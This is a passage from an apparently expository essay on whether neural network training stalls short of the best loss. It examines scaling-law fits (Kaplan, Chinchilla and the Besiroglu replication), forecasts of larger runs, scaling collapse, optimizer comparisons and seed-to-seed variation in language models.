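Theoretical results on saddle points are more encouraging. Frye cites proofs that gradient descent ends in a local minimum if every saddle has at least one direction of clear downward curvature. The two-parameter loss (vw − 1)² satisfies this condition, and all its minima have zero loss. Deep linear networks also have saddle points but no local minima worse than the global minimum.

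The strongest guarantees for nonlinear networks apply to extremely wide ones. Two of the proofs Frye discusses show that gradient descent from a random start gets as close as desired to the global minimum if every layer is wide enough. Each parameter in such a wide network has to change only slightly, so the output is almost a linear function of the changes. With squared error, the loss surface is then nearly a convex bowl, a shape in which every local minimum is global.

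The required widths are far too large to be practical. In one proof, the width grows with the fourth power of the number of training examples. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Frye puts the required width at more than 10^19 units per layer. In the other proof, it grows with the thirtieth power, which is about 10^143 for MNIST. The proofs show only that these widths are sufficient, so narrower networks may also train well.

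Nearly linear training also leaves out much of what makes deep networks useful. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a network's internal representations hardly change in this regime, and that linear models avoid the non-convex part of the problem. Other infinite-width limits let the representations change. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, cite a proof that training in one such limit reaches the global optimum under mild assumptions for networks with a single hidden layer.

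Experiments on ordinary image networks give a different reason for optimism, because they show that paths of low loss can connect separately trained networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found that the straight line between two such networks crossed a region of high loss, but a path with a single bend could avoid it. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths by placing a chain of points between two solutions and moving it towards lower loss.

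Such paths suggest that the two solutions belong to one connected region rather than to separate basins. They don't show that this region has the lowest loss available, and the loss could be much lower elsewhere.

Gamst and Walker used the same chain method to connect their failed runs to the perfect solution they had constructed. The loss surface was flat and slightly bumpy along most of each path, and the loss dropped sharply only near the perfect solution. Although the barriers along these paths were fairly low, no training run followed one to the perfect solution.

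### Convex models that produce power laws

Simon and colleagues consider it an open question why the loss follows a power law. Several solvable models nevertheless produce one, and in many of them training cannot get stuck. Velikanov and Yarotsky study a network that is already close to a perfect solution, where its training is approximately linear. The error then splits into independent components, and each shrinks at its own rate:

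L(t) = ½ · Σ c_n² · exp(−2λ_n t)

Here t is training time, c_n is the initial size of component n, and λ_n determines how fast it shrinks. Suppose that λ_n falls as n^(−ν), and that the components beyond the nth together contribute an amount proportional to n^(−κ). By time t, training has mostly removed the components for which λ_n · t is greater than 1, which are roughly the first t^(1/ν). The rest contribute a loss proportional to

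t^(−κ/ν)

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer that learns to tell whether a point lies inside a region of d-dimensional space, the loss falls as a power law in training time, with exponent 1/(d + 1). With d = 4, training ten times as long removes about 37% of the remaining loss.

The loss surface in this model is a convex bowl, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. It has no bad local minimum, and the calculation assumes that a perfect solution is nearby. The loss declines slowly only because of the components with small λ_n. If real training resembles this model, it should produce a power law when nothing obstructs it. But the model assumes there are no bad minima, so it cannot show that a power law rules them out.

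### Power laws without power-law data

In the linear models, the power law comes from power laws in the data or in quantities derived from it. A related theory treats the loss as a sum of many separately learned skills whose frequencies follow a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether the loss can follow a power law without such structure. The researchers generated random walks on a network of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 randomly placed links, then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. Neither the walks nor the links followed a power law, but the loss did. A power law fitted the loss as a function of the amount of data with a mean squared error about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve.

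The task can also be solved by a simple program that counts how often each node follows each other node. Its excess loss falls roughly as 1/D for large amounts of data D. The transformers' reducible loss also followed a smooth power law, but it fell more slowly, approximately as D^(−0.75). Ten times the data therefore removes about 90% of the excess loss for the counting program and about 82% for the transformers. This shows that a smooth power law needn't be the best one available. It doesn't prove that training got stuck, because a learner can use data inefficiently for other reasons.

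The same paper defines the loss in a scaling law as the lowest loss over a sweep of training settings, which excludes badly tuned runs. When its researchers refitted 245 data points from the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, they also left out the five with the highest loss, which looked poorly optimized. The fitted law therefore describes training that went well, as does the rule about well-tuned models discussed earlier.

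### A power law caused by slow training

One recent theory attributes part of the power law to training itself. Language models use softmax to turn a score for each possible token into probabilities. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) argues that when one token should get nearly all the probability, softmax and cross-entropy together make both the loss and the gradient shrink as power laws. The paper calls this a fundamental optimization bottleneck and derives a loss proportional to t^(−1/3), where t is training time.

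A simplified calculation gives the same exponent. Suppose that a model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to become more confident, by multiplying all its scores by a growing factor s. The remaining loss comes mostly from contexts in which the two best scores are nearly tied, and the share of such contexts is about 1/s. The loss is then about 1/s and its slope −1/s², so gradient descent increases s at the rate 1/s². Solving this equation gives

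s ≈ (3t)^(1/3), so L ≈ (3t)^(−1/3)

The model never meets a barrier, but its learning keeps slowing, and training ten times as long removes only about 54% of this part of the loss. The later paper *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the result to the softmax inside attention, which has the same difficulty when a model should attend to only a few tokens.

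Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this term with two others:

L = c₁ · t^(−1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

Here t is training time adjusted for the learning rate, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers and E is the irreducible loss. They attribute the first term to imperfect training, the second to the network being too narrow to represent everything separately, and the third to it having too few layers to average out errors. They propose that the exponents are the same across a wide range of data and architectures, and that the choice of data and architecture affects only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃.

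If they are right, a smooth scaling law can include a large optimization error. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the formula puts the three reducible parts of the loss in the ratio 3:2:1, with unfinished training accounting for half. More of the same training continues to lower this part, so the run has not stalled, but a better optimizer might remove it sooner. Liu and Gore note that Muon, a newer optimizer, appears to train faster than Adam by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. Runs with Adam can therefore follow a smooth power law and still have a higher loss than another optimizer would reach with the same compute.

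The evidence for the first term is fairly good. When Liu and Gore left its exponent free in fits to four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The width and depth terms have weaker support, and Liu and Gore describe the whole scheme as a hypothesis that needs more verification. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports results that fit the scheme less well. The exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 on text from a very simple language model to about 0.50 on more complex text, and the exponent for data was mostly around 0.5. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and later settle at one-third. The small transformers in those experiments might belong to the earlier stage, but nobody has yet shown where that stage ends.

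Even a perfect fit to this formula would not rule out a stall, because Liu and Gore fit each Pythia model with its own final loss, the level its curve approaches after very long training. If one model were stuck 0.05 above the best loss it could reach, its curve could still follow t^(−1/3) exactly and level off 0.05 higher. Comparing it with the other models might reveal the difference, but not if all of them were stuck the same amount above their best losses.

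## How closely scaling experiments follow the predicted loss

Theory leaves open whether large networks have bad minima, so the argument that training runs rarely get stuck depends on experiments. In a scaling experiment, researchers take models of the same design but different sizes, train them on various amounts of data, and fit a formula to the final losses. They then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger run, carry out that run, and compare the result with the prediction.

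The settings of each run also affect its loss. Searching for the best learning rate at every size would take too much compute, so researchers usually tune small models and use a rule to set the learning rate for larger ones. If the rule is poor, the large runs could train badly even though the small ones trained well. The model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, from the open language-model project Marin, describes a rule that includes the factor (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is the number in a reference run. Other things being equal, a run on ten times as many tokens gets half the learning rate.

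The fitted curve describes well-tuned runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares an ordinary scaling law, which predicts the loss at the best settings, with several models meant to predict the loss at any settings. None of those models predicted the loss of larger runs as accurately as the scaling law. The loss is therefore easier to predict for runs at the best settings than for all runs.

### The curves of 2020

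Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables that represent tokens as lists of numbers). Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted one power law for each resource, for cases where the other resources don't hold the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

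L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, divided as well as possible between model size and data. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%. None of the formulas includes a term for irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of this in their largest runs.

The fits were close, with some exceptions. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for loss during training fitted poorly in the first steps, and their formula for loss based on model and dataset size fitted poorly for the runs on the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens. Single-layer networks made a visible lump in the compute curve, and they excluded these networks from the power-law fit. They estimated that loss varied by roughly 0.02 between random seeds.

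The fit of loss against model size and training time used only "stable, Adam-optimized training runs". Most of the models were trained with Adam, but those above a billion parameters used Adafactor, an optimizer that needs less memory, so the fit excludes them. The restriction to stable runs matters more here, because it means the quality of the fit can't show how often training fails. If a tenth of all runs had become unstable, a fit to the stable ones would look just as good.

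Training can become unstable even in well-run projects. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model using largely the same recipe that had worked well at 8 billion. The loss became unstable between about steps 70,000 and 80,000, and the team had to change the run partway through to fix it. A plot of final losses would not reveal this instability, because the repaired model would appear as an ordinary point.

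### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their three methods were to follow the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, to find the best model size at nine fixed levels, and to fit a formula to all the final losses:

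L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term represents the limits of a network with N parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the third term to limited data and to training for a limited number of steps, which ends before the model has converged. The loss predicted for a normal training run on D tokens therefore already includes some optimization error.

They tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give

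L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they recovered 245 losses from the colours of the points in a published plot, to within about 0.01. The published constants did not fit these points well, partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849. The program used to find the best constants had also stopped too early, as the original researchers later confirmed. It produced error bars so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

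So the curve fit was itself an optimization that ended short of the best solution, and no one could have detected this from the smoothness of the resulting formula.

| Constants | E | Size term for Chinchilla | Data term for Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Predicted loss with 100 times the parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
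| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 1.85 |

The two sets of constants predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla, but their predictions differ by 0.1 for a model with 10,000 times the compute. The reducible part of Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 under the first set and 0.16 under the second. Forecasters who use E as the lowest loss training can achieve are relying on an estimate that changed by 0.12 when someone repeated the fit.

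### A smooth curve from a recipe that was not the best

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models, with the best model size growing as C^0.73, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same exponent with three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With 10,000 times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 gives a model about 830 times as large, trained on 12 times the data. An exponent of 0.50 gives 100 times as much of each.

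Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues usually trained for 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total, while the learning rate fell gradually to zero. They used the loss partway through these runs as the result for shorter training. But lowering the learning rate reduces the loss, and at 30 billion tokens, for example, the rate was still high. A run scheduled to end there would have reached a lower loss.

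These midway readings overstate the loss of shorter runs, so they made training on less data look less effective than it is. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the 2020 conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The excess loss is optimization error, because the same network could have reached a lower loss with the same number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the schedule hardly mattered, but they had checked this only for models trained nearly to convergence.

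However, the schedule may not be the main cause of the disagreement. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) found that learning rate decay was not essential to the later result. The paper traced the difference mainly to the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warmup (the initial period when the learning rate rises) and optimizer settings that need to change with model size.

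Models that followed the older advice may have trained well, but their developers used too much compute on parameters and too little on data. Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, with about the same compute as Chinchilla. The rounded formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. According to the same formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters and half its tokens would match Gopher's loss with a quarter of the compute. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, matching Gopher would take about 43% of the compute.

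Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test documents. Some of that improvement may come from Chinchilla's use of AdamW, a variant of Adam that lowers the loss somewhat. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, more direct test at 10^21 operations, where the model size they recommended clearly beat the size recommended in 2020. However, they had only two comparable runs at large scale, and a slight bend in their results might mean that even their own recommended sizes are too large.

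The 2020 curves therefore stayed smooth over many orders of magnitude even though the training recipe behind them wasted much of the compute. This is close to the shared shortfall described earlier in the argument about scatter. Anyone who had used the 2020 curve to forecast the improvement from more compute would have underestimated it once they switched to the better recipe.

### Forecasts of larger runs

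A formula that fits the runs it was based on may still mispredict the loss of a new one. The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on the language model GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve came very close to GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. The company says it made the prediction shortly after training began. It did not disclose the model's size, data or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the fit or check whether OpenAI left out any runs.

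Marin's Delphi experiment is easier to examine because the models are public. *Meta Models* (2026) describes it as 88 runs with a single recipe. The fit uses 81 of them, which took between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 operations each. The other seven are three seeds at 10^21, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23, which has 333 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The Delphi team's forecast missed the final losses of these seven by an average of 0.018.

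A plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the same 81 runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. *Meta Models* reduced the error to 0.009 by adding a correction from TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, but it tested this on runs that had already finished. All three forecasts are for the same models, so most of the 0.149 error comes from the formula. Someone relying on the plain formula could have mistaken its error for a failure of training.

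These small errors in loss correspond to large differences in compute. On the Chinchilla curve near 10^22 operations, a difference of 0.018 in loss corresponds to about 30% more or less compute, and a difference of 0.149 to roughly a factor of ten. The conversion is approximate because Delphi measures loss on other texts. With a forecast accurate to 0.02, researchers can detect a stall that leaves the loss far above the prediction, but they will usually miss one that raises it by 0.01.

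The errors also grew with the distance extrapolated. With the TabPFN correction, they averaged 0.005 at 10^21 operations and 0.006 at 10^22, but the run at 10^23 missed by 0.032. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast's range in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, so errors should tend to grow farther out. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the excess loss at 333 times the compute is off by about 6%. A single run isn't enough to tell whether the larger miss came from the fit, the seed or the training.

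Similar forecasts work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to models of particle collisions, using budgets of up to 3 × 10^18 operations. It then predicts the losses of five later models, the largest trained with 113 times that compute, and every prediction is within 1% of the measured loss. For each of the 136 combinations of budget and model size in the fit, the researchers tried several learning rates and seeds and kept only the run with the lowest loss, so the law predicts the loss of a good run.

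Researchers can make such tests more convincing by publishing the forecast before the run. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reports that Marin did this for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. Marin predicted a loss of 2.252, and the run reportedly ended lower, which is a good result for the run but still a forecasting error.

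These results are impressive, but there are few of them. Even if none of the seven held-out Delphi runs stalled, the stall rate could still be as high as 35%, by the method used earlier for a record of clean runs. Adding the five particle physics models lowers this limit to 22% if all twelve runs are independent, but they probably aren't, because the Delphi runs share a recipe. A team that had made a bad forecast, or whose largest run had failed, would also have had less reason to publish.

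### How much the choice of runs matters

Small runs determine the forecast, so one that stalls can distort it. *Small-Scale Experiments* shows that, for a simple power law, the logarithm of the predicted loss is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the measured losses. Suppose we use five runs, each ten times larger than the one before, to forecast the loss of a run 100 times larger than the biggest. The biggest run then has a weight of 1.0 and the smallest a weight of −0.6. If the biggest run's loss is 1% too high, the forecast is also 1% too high, but the same error in the smallest run makes the curve look too steep and the forecast 0.6% too low.

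Researchers have good reason to remove bad runs, but they need a rule for recognizing them. Five of the points that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. These were large models trained on very little data, and nobody knows why they did so badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used a measure of misfit that gives little weight to outliers. Their formula fitted the runs below 10^21 operations less well, so this measure treated many of them as outliers.

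*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) applies a different filter to the same recovered data. It excludes runs with a loss above 3.15, because the plot doesn't show each run's learning rate schedule. A high loss might come from short training, a small model or a badly chosen schedule, and the threshold can't distinguish these causes.

Even without any bad runs, the accuracy of the predicted loss depends heavily on the range of model sizes and amounts of data used in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on Farseer, a grid of runs that covers many model sizes and amounts of data. The formula explains 99.5% of the variation in loss over the full grid, but its error on the runs farthest from the fitted range is about three times its error within that range. When the fit uses only an L-shaped part of the grid, the error on those distant runs grows another fourfold. A formula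 that lets model size and data interact, fitted to the same L-shaped part, reduces that error by more than 80%.

The 2025 Gemstones study was designed to expose this dependence. Its researchers released more than 4,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) from transformers of up to 2 billion parameters, varying the width, depth, learning rate and how the learning rate falls at the end of training. They found that the advice drawn from a scaling law, such as the best model shape or size for a given compute budget, can change greatly depending on which checkpoints are used to fit it.

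Accurate loss forecasts don't guarantee a good choice of model size either. In *ScAn-Bench* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs better than a simple power law, but it has no such advantage in predicting the best model size, for which a simple power law is very accurate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats the underlying problem as a case of the Rashomon effect, in which several fits match the data about equally well but lead to different predictions.

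Zhao recommends looking at the residuals, the gaps between measured and fitted losses. Residuals that look random may be noise, but if they rise or fall steadily with model size, the formula may have the wrong shape, or training may be getting worse as the models grow. It's often impossible to tell which of these two explanations is right from final losses alone, which is one reason to look at the whole course of training.

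### Scaling collapse

A large model's loss curve lies below a small model's and extends over more compute, but the two can have the same shape. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, tested this by rescaling both axes. They measured progress as the fraction x of training completed, and divided the excess loss at each moment by the excess loss at the end:

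ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

For example, suppose E is 2.0. A small model has a loss of 3.3 halfway through training and 3.0 at the end, so its ℓ at the halfway point is 1.3/1.0, or 1.3. A larger model has losses of 2.65 and 2.5 at the same points, so its ℓ is 0.65/0.5, which is also 1.3. If the two models' values of ℓ agree throughout training, the curves collapse onto one.

Qiu and colleagues show why a scaling law can produce this. Suppose that the loss after t tokens, for a model with p parameters, is E + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), in suitable units. Using compute as well as possible requires μ · t^(−μ) = ν · p^(−ν) at the end of training. The two terms are then in the same proportion for every model, and dividing by the final excess loss removes the model size:

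ℓ(x) = (r · x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1), with r = ν/μ

This derivation covers training with a constant learning rate. For a falling learning rate, the paper explains the collapse by also modeling the noise in gradient descent.

With a constant learning rate, the normalized curves of different models matched closely, differing about as much as the curves of one model with different seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero, they differed by even less for up to the last half of training, which Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse. Supercollapse is possible because each curve is divided by its own final excess loss. A run with a lucky seed tends to have a low loss both late in training and at the end, so the division cancels much of the luck.

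Bad settings were visible early in the normalized loss curves. In one experiment, networks of every width used the same learning rate instead of one adjusted with μP, a set of rules for scaling the starting parameters and learning rates. At small sizes, the final losses were almost identical with or without μP, but the normalized curves already disagreed. In another experiment, transformers learning to predict chess moves trained on data that grew too fast with model size. The scaling law became only slightly worse, but the normalized curves clearly no longer matched across model sizes.

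These transformers had only 10 million to 80 million parameters. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the method to a family of language models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They divided by the final loss without subtracting E, which aligned their curves better. The curves collapsed when the models had the same learning rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same value of

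τ = B / (η · λ · D)

B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) and D the number of training tokens. τ is roughly the share of training over which the optimizer averages its updates. In Llama 2, an older model family from Meta, τ and the number of tokens per parameter differ between models, so the curves don't collapse onto a single curve. Curves that fail to collapse are therefore a warning only if the training recipe should have made them match.

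A real fault occurred while training Celerity's 1.8-billion-parameter model. Its ordinary loss curve, even after smoothing, began to rise only after 90% of training. Comparing the run with the normalized curve of the 500-million-parameter model showed that it began drifting at about 60%. At 234 tokens per parameter, the gap between those two points is roughly 126 billion training tokens.

The early date also helped Bergsma and colleagues find the cause. The drift began when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers, so they stopped suspecting repeated data late in training. They traced it to a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss, which occurred only when the computers processed the data in pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the drift, the run followed the reference curve. Continuing the run unchanged would not have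 corrected the error, but the error was in the software and did not involve a local minimum.

Because a run in progress has no final loss to divide by, Bergsma and colleagues choose the divisor that best aligns its loss curve between 25% and 50% of training with the reference curve. The loss curve of a run that stalls later will then rise above the reference, but a run whose loss is too high by a constant proportion from the start of that stretch onward will match it perfectly.

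Collapse likewise cannot reveal faults that all models share. If poor training makes every model's excess loss 25% too high throughout, the factor of 1.25 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of ℓ and cancels. A model can also drift from the common curve for a harmless reason. The larger Celerity models with 234 tokens per parameter did so late in training because their loss on the training data fell faster, while their loss on other text stayed on trend.

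Bergsma and colleagues also used the method to choose among several values of weight decay during training. They could pick one with nearly the best final loss after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Picking the run with the lowest loss at that point failed for the smaller model. Developers who can stop poor runs this early save a lot of compute, and fewer poor runs reach a final loss that could be included in a scaling plot.

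### Better optimizers lower the curve

Training the same networks on the same data with a better optimizer is the most direct way to reveal a shared shortfall. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) did this in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, using models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Their baseline was AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

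AdamW uses a running average of past gradients to smooth out noise. This average normally covers a fixed number of recent steps, however long training lasts. The new optimizer, ADANA, lengthens the average as training goes on, so that it always covers a similar fraction of the run. A simple version of this idea was unstable because noise from old gradients built up, so Ferbach and colleagues added a damping factor to control it.

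With the best settings, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as ADANA to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage persisted as the models grew. On the Chinchilla curve, a factor of 1.4 in compute corresponds to a difference of about 0.03 in loss for a model with 2.6 billion parameters, though these experiments used different data. The AdamW runs must have had an optimization error at least as large as the gap in loss, since the same networks reached a lower loss with ADANA on the same number of tokens. Yet the AdamW losses also followed a smooth curve. Ferbach and colleagues fitted a broken power law, a curve whose slope changes with scale, to the losses from each optimizer and assumed the same irreducible loss for both.

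The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. All the main runs used small batches of 32 sequences, and the evidence for larger batches is preliminary. The learning rates for the largest models came from a rule fitted to smaller ones, so some of the gap there could be due to ADANA having a better rule. The people who designed ADANA also ran the comparison.

Ferbach and colleagues also summarize less favorable comparisons. A 2025 study by Semenov and colleagues found that two newer optimizers, MARS and AdEMAMix, consistently beat AdamW, while most of the others did about as well as AdamW or worse. Also in 2025, Wen and colleagues found that the best optimizers at small scale lost much of their advantage as models grew. An improvement measured on small models may therefore be smaller on large ones, even if both curves are smooth.

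Comparing optimizers too early in training can also mislead. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW, AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through training but finished with a notably lower loss. Someone who stopped both runs halfway would have chosen Adam, the worse optimizer, and could still have obtained a smooth scaling curve with it.

These experiments give only a lower bound on the optimization error of earlier runs. Years of work on optimizers have produced savings of tens of percent, rather than factors of a hundred, which is some evidence that ordinary training isn't far from what similar methods can achieve. It is weaker evidence that training gets close to the best solutions the networks could represent, because most of the other optimizers also follow gradients downhill from a random start and might miss the same solutions.

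## Repeated runs that differ only in their random seed

A scaling plot usually shows one run at each size, so a point above the curve could mean either a bad run or a poorly chosen formula. To tell which, researchers repeat the run with the same network, dataset and settings, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. If training often fell into local minima of different depths, the repeats would end at different losses. This test needs no fitted curve, so it is the most direct check on whether runs of a given kind stall. But like a smooth curve, it cannot reveal a shortfall that every run shares.

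### Fifty runs of five small language models

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run took 143,000 steps of about two million tokens, or roughly 300 billion tokens of English text in total.

The researchers report the spread mainly as accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which varied little between runs of the same model size. They used four tests on which every model beat guessing, and called a run an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss.

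Two of the fifty runs were bad, a rate of 4%. By the method used earlier for clean records, the true rate could be as high as 12%. Both bad runs were among the ten at the largest size. If every run had been equally likely to fail, two failures would both be in that group only about 4% of the time, so this is weak evidence that larger models fail more often. The results from those ten runs alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 51%.

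The outlier rule can also miss failures when several runs fail. If three runs out of ten had failed equally badly, they would have raised the standard deviation so much that each would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The loss spikes are a useful second check because they don't depend on this calculation.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for earlier signs of trouble in the parameters. They summarized each checkpoint by statistics such as the average size and spread of the parameters, then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later fell back to an earlier one. Both departed from the normal order long before their accuracy dropped. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy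 reliably, so stopping a run at that point would save a developer little.

These two failures look more like instability than like settling into a poor local minimum. The spread of the singular values, which measure how strongly the network's weight matrices stretch their inputs, rose and then collapsed. The experiment doesn't show whether the runs would have recovered with further training.

The smaller models had a different problem, which affected all their seeds similarly. Accuracy fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to earlier work on "saturation", in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the predictions it has to make. Because the seeds share this problem, comparing them would not reveal it, but it is visible in the accuracy curves.

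### Seed variation in published models

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) found a higher upper limit in a wider survey, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which collected the losses of 485 published models. They report that the choice of starting parameters can change the loss by up to 4%, and that restarts of the same architecture vary by up to 3.5%. By comparison, the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated is less than 1% of a typical loss.

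A 4% difference in loss is large on a scaling curve. With the compute exponent of 0.05 from 2020, it corresponds to about a 2.2-fold (1.04^20) difference in compute. Choshen and colleagues also cite an experiment with 400-million-parameter models in which doubling the training tokens lowered the loss by roughly 4%. An unlucky seed can therefore raise the loss about as much as halving the training data. However, these differences between seeds are maximums, so we can't tell from them whether most runs vary this much or a few bad ones account for the range.

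Errors in the code can affect the loss far more than the seed does. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model has two versions because its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code. According to Choshen and colleagues, the losses of the two versions differ by 40%.

The survey also shows that including one unusual run, Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, made some scaling-law predictions worse. Cross-validation, which tests a fit on points left out of it, did not identify that model as the cause. Choshen and colleagues recommend training more models of different sizes instead of repeating each size with several seeds. This is efficient for fitting a curve, but it makes it harder to tell whether any single run stalled.

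### Equal losses from different solutions

Runs with different seeds can reach the same loss with different parameters. The two-parameter loss from the first section, (vw − 1)², is zero at both v = w = 1 and v = w = −1. Gradient descent reaches the first solution from v = w = 0.01 and the second from v = w = −0.01, so a small change in the starting point changes the final parameters but not the final loss. On the straight line between the two solutions, the loss rises to 1 at the origin. Researchers call this rise a loss barrier.

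Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured the same sensitivity in real networks. They trained a small image classifier, made a copy partway through, and slightly changed the copy's parameters. Both versions then trained on identical data in an identical order, without any other source of randomness. At the end, the researchers measured the barrier between them:

barrier = max over a of [L(a·θ + (1 − a)·θ′) − a·L(θ) − (1 − a)·L(θ′)]

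Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of parameters, L is the training loss, and a goes from 0 to 1 along the line from θ to θ′. Changing a single parameter at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the starting parameters to produce a barrier.

The final losses hardly differed. With the standard recipe, the perturbed networks ended with a training loss of 0.13, give or take 0.01, and classified about 89% of test images correctly. Other recipes gave similar numbers, partly because Kwok and colleagues chose each recipe's training time so that the average loss ended below 0.15. The small spread within one recipe is more informative, since all its runs had the same number of steps.

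A barrier could arise just because the two networks store the same units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the units to match, but this did not lower the barriers. They also found that averaging two networks' outputs improved accuracy more when the networks' internal representations differed more, so the networks had probably learned different things. Using wider, shallower networks and raising the learning rate more slowly made training less sensitive, but no combination they tried removed the barriers completely.

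These results contradict the idea that training always finds the same minimum, but training may still rarely find a bad one. A barrier on the straight line between two solutions doesn't even prove that they lie in separate basins, because the bent paths described earlier may still connect them.

### How much language models agree across seeds

For language models, researchers can compare the predicted probabilities directly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five PolyPythias seeds at each size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

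KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s))

The sum covers every possible next token s, and p and q are the probabilities from two models. Suppose both models give the correct token a probability of 0.5. The first gives two wrong tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the second reverses these two probabilities. Both models have a loss of 0.69 on this token, but the divergence between them is 0.42.

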